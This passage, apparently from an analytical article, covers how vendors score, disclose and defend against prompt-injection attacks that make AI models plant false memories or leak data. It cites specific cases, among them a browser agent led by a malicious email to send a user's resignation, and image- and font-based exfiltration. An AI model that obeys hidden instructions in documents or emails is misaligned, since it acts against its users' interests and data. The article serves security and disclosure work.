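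Analysts should assume a reasonable worst case rather than treat a silly demonstration, such as a note that the user is 102, as the most an attacker could do. But FIRST excludes threats to life or property from CVSS, so an analyst who follows the specification would struggle to count an allergic reaction that might result if an attacker deleted a note about the user's nut allergy.

Leaks don't automatically get the high rating either. Disclosing a postal code might count as a low loss of confidentiality, which would also score 4.3.

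CVSS lets an organisation adjust a score to fit its own needs. A hospital that considered integrity especially important could raise the score for a rewritten memory from 6.5 to 8.3.

### What if nobody can patch the model?

OpenAI first justified excluding model safety issues from its bounty by saying they weren't discrete bugs, which is an unusual reason. In the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, only two vendors said they excluded AI flaws because the flaws couldn't be patched, while eight cited insufficient impact.

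NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest argument of this kind. It says CVEs should track discrete, fixable weaknesses, and that models in general are susceptible to hostile input, so a CVE for one model would only restate what is true of models generally. NVIDIA compares a model to the database in an SQL injection attack, which runs the query as designed, while the fault lies with the application that passed the query on.

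The comparison supports treating memory injection as a vulnerability in the assistant. The memory tool is part of the application, and the vendor chose to let the model use it right after reading a stranger's document. A vendor can therefore accept all of NVIDIA's claims about models and still need to fix a flaw in its own product.

Vendors have shipped discrete fixes for prompt injection flaws in applications. For example, the CVE for the GitLab flaw that let an attacker extract a private issue lists the exact versions affected. According to CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security centre, the range ends at version 17.6.5 in one release line and at later versions in two others.

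Vendors can change models too. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on the browser's agent that OpenAI's automated tester found. When the user asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads a malicious email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the model against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

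OpenAI handled an unwanted action as a security problem and released a fix, even though the attacker stole no data. The fix wasn't a patch in the usual sense, because OpenAI can't guarantee that it will stop a reworded email.

The CVE Program's rules recommend issuing an identifier whether or not a fix exists. They also recommend treating insecure default settings as vulnerabilities. That arguably applies to Amazon, whose customers have to switch on the filter it recommends for protection against memory injection.

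### Unreliable attacks and endless variants

Google published a review of the first year of its AI bounty in December 2024, the same month that Rehberger reported his Gemini attack. Google had received more than 140 reports and paid over $50,000. About one in six reports led a product team to make a change, about the same rate as across all of Google's bounties. However, Google had ruled jailbreaks out of scope, so the comparison may leave out many of the hardest cases.

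Google also explained why these reports are hard to check. Closely related models can respond differently to the same text, and a problem can disappear and return as training changes. When an attack fails, the triager may have done something wrong, the report may be mistaken, or the attack may work only once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, a triager who tries it 100 times still has more than a one in three chance of never seeing it succeed.

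This is a good reason to ask researchers for a log of repeated attempts. It isn't a good reason to move a confirmed attack out of the security category, because CVSS already has a setting for attacks that depend on conditions beyond the attacker's control. Choosing it lowers the score for a rewritten memory from 6.5 to 5.3, and for the false note about diet from 4.3 to 3.1, which counts as low severity. (Microsoft gave Rehberger's Copilot leak a score of 5.3, so it presumably chose that setting.)

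In the same review, Google gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. Jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, which makes the harm hard to assess. Google also found it hard to decide when two jailbreaks were the same, which matters because the programme pays only the first person to report a flaw. And a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so stopping them all may be infeasible.

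The point about the user's own session doesn't carry over to memory injection, because a third party changes someone else's data.

The other reasons apply only partly here. An attacker can reword a hidden passage indefinitely, and a vendor would soon become unwilling to pay for every version. But all the versions may depend on the same missing control, such as a check before the assistant saves anything from an outside document. If so, the vendor can treat them as one flaw, pay the first reporter and add the check.

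The CVE Program's rules recommend against counting a way around a detector as a vulnerability, with exceptions such as when the product explicitly claims to detect the attack pattern that got through. So a researcher who rewords an attack to get past a filter may have no new vulnerability to report, but that doesn't excuse the lack of a check on the memory write itself.

### Visible notes and wanted notes

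Users can usually see their saved notes and delete false ones, which is a fair reason to rate an attack as less severe. But this only helps if the user notices the false notes, and it doesn't restore notes the attack deleted.

A better objection is that some memories saved from documents are useful. Someone who uploads a CV may be glad that the assistant remembers their job, even if they didn't ask it to. Piao and colleagues quote GitHub as accepting a low risk from some AI flaws as a "security/usability trade-off", and a vendor could say the same about memory. An assistant can misjudge what its user wanted without anyone having attacked it.

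The difference is clear in the dinner example because the instructions were hidden. It would be less clear if the document had stated, in plain view, that the user was vegetarian. An assistant that builds its memory from files might record that statement without following any instruction. The note would be just as false, and a stranger could have planted the statement deliberately, but a filter for injected instructions would not catch it. Vendors could reasonably classify some of these cases as errors and others as attacks, depending on whether the product treated a stranger's statement as if it came from the user.

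### Why vendors repair the leak

The developer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that let an attacker steal data through an injected instruction: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of them stops the theft. An assistant that can't read the user's email or other people's documents isn't much use, so vendors restrict external communication. In his Embrace The Red account of attacking Copilot, Rehberger calls this restriction the only one a vendor can realistically enforce.

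It is enforceable because code outside the model can make the decision. For example, OpenAI's check against its index of public addresses works even if someone has deceived the model. Similarly, a Google component identifies images in Gemini's replies that are hosted on outside servers and doesn't display them.

Leaks are also easier to test for, since no simple check can tell whether a note about someone's diet is true.

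These are sound reasons for repairing leaks first, but they don't make the memory write harmless.

Blocking exfiltration channels is also ongoing work, because products keep gaining new ones. After Microsoft restricted images in Copilot, Rehberger used a font instead. Google's restrictions on images and links in Gemini didn't cover the browsing tool that Tenable used. Developers also have to apply the defence each time. Embrace The Red warns that developers at OpenAI may not know about the company's current check on web addresses and could leave it out, as happened with url_safe in the Mac app.

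By comparison, an assistant may have only one or two tools that write to memory, so a vendor that guarded those tools would have fewer places where it could forget to add a guard.

### Could code block the write?

The same kind of code can restrict memory. When an application fetches a web page or opens a file, it can mark the conversation as containing outside content. It can then apply the restriction regardless of how the attacker worded the hidden passage.

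The strictest option is to disable the memory tool for the rest of the conversation. A ban that ended after one reply would not stop Rehberger's delayed attacks. By late 2025, OpenAI had a broadly similar rule for ChatGPT's connectors, though Radware found that files could still trigger memory writes.

David C recommends a broader principle from a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A stranger who emails the user isn't allowed to edit the user's notes, so an assistant reading the email shouldn't be able to edit them either.

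The Record reports that the idea's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Even if a vendor applied it only to memory, an assistant that had searched the web for a recipe couldn't then save the user's remark about a nut allergy. If a user uploaded a CV and asked the assistant to remember it, they would have to type out the details in a new chat.

**Asking for approval** has fewer drawbacks. The application could show the proposed note with its source and save it only if the user approves. A user who saw "is vegetarian, from Team dinner plans" would probably refuse. Approval should require clicking a button in the application, not answering a question in the chat, because Rehberger's attack on Gemini relied on the user typing "yes".

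People get tired of being asked to approve memory writes. OpenAI argues that frequent false alarms about links can train people to click through warnings without thinking. An attacker could also write a memory bland enough that most users would approve it, such as a preference for a particular brand of software. A vendor can send fewer requests by asking only when the conversation contains outside content. Asking users to confirm the deletion of all memories would rarely interrupt them, since they so rarely want it.

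Neither method fully covers memory that a background process builds from past chats, files and email. That process runs after the conversation ends, so there may be no single moment to ask the user. The vendor would have to label outside text when it arrives, keep the label attached, and either exclude that text or ask the user about any note that depends on it. That is harder than guarding one tool, and it could make the assistant remember less.

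OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human agent should have in a similar situation, and then building those. Its example is a customer service worker who can issue refunds only up to a limit that the company's systems enforce. A human assistant who read in a stranger's letter that the boss had become a vegetarian would presumably check with the boss before changing the lunch order, and ChatGPT could check with its user in the same way.

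### Who should bear the remaining risk?

The David C post describes prompt injection as a residual risk, meaning one that remains after an organisation has applied its defences. He assigns it to security teams and whoever owns the risk in an organisation. They should limit what the system can do, log its actions, and consider not using a language model if they can't tolerate what is left. He wrote the post for security professionals and doesn't ask ordinary users to protect themselves. (He thanks Rehberger for discussions, so the two aren't entirely independent voices.)

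OpenAI agrees that prompt injection is unlikely to be fully "solved" and compares it with scams aimed at people. It accepts responsibility for training its models and adding safeguards, but its *Understanding prompt injections* also advises users to limit an agent's access to data, check confirmation requests carefully, and give specific instructions instead of broad ones.

OpenAI wrote this advice mainly for agents. It offers little protection against the dinner document, because the user needed the assistant to read the document and had made a specific request for a summary. In the attacks that researchers have described, ChatGPT also saved notes without asking for confirmation.

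The Decoder argues that OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with scams shifts responsibility onto users, because people can learn to recognise a scam, but only OpenAI can provide a technical fix for prompt injection. This is a fair criticism of the safety tips, but it is less fair to OpenAI's position as a whole, because OpenAI also uses the comparison to argue that the system should limit the damage when an injection succeeds.

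The CVE Program's rules recommend that an issuer disclose a vulnerability and assign it an identifier if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone other than the vendor needs to act or assess the risk. A planted memory that only the user can remove meets the second condition.

Under these rules, an issuer can't refuse a CVE identifier solely because a product runs in the cloud. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's policy of generally not issuing CVEs for problems on its servers. OpenAI could reply that it also considers whether a flaw is exploitable and important, and the rules do leave issuers room for judgement.

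The rules also support describing a leak and a memory write separately, because issuers should give different identifiers to vulnerabilities that a vendor can fix independently. By this test, Rehberger's font leak in Copilot and the memory writes were different vulnerabilities, since Microsoft fixed them months apart.

If a vendor disputes that a memory write is a vulnerability, a public record can still present both sides. When the CVE Board discussed this policy in October 2025, some participants wanted a group to make final rulings on disputed entries, while others preferred to let readers see both positions and decide. Users who read even a disputed entry about memory injection would know to check their notes.

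### One form for safety and security

Researchers who study disclosure have proposed letting people report an AI flaw without classifying it first. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about existing reporting options, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic. It was often unclear what a system would accept, even after careful reading, and the same problem could fit more than one of OpenAI's forms.

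They propose a single form for reporting any flaw, whether it concerns safety, security or something else. The researcher's answers determine how the report is sorted, and the researcher can then send it to several vendors at once. This would suit memory injection well, because Rehberger had to report much the same weakness separately to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Windsurf. Each vendor would still choose its own label and decide whether to fix anything.

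A shared record would also help people who study these flaws. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) analysed AI-related entries in the CVE list from 2021 to 2025 to see whether the CVE programme is ready for AI flaws. A search of that list will miss most of the memory injection reports to OpenAI and Google, since flaws in hosted assistants seldom get an entry.

The developers Longpre and colleagues consulted also wanted better technical details in reports. They need to know the model, its version and how the researcher accessed it, but most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. A triager who knew only the model could have tested Rehberger's Mac app leak in a browser, where it didn't work, and closed the report.
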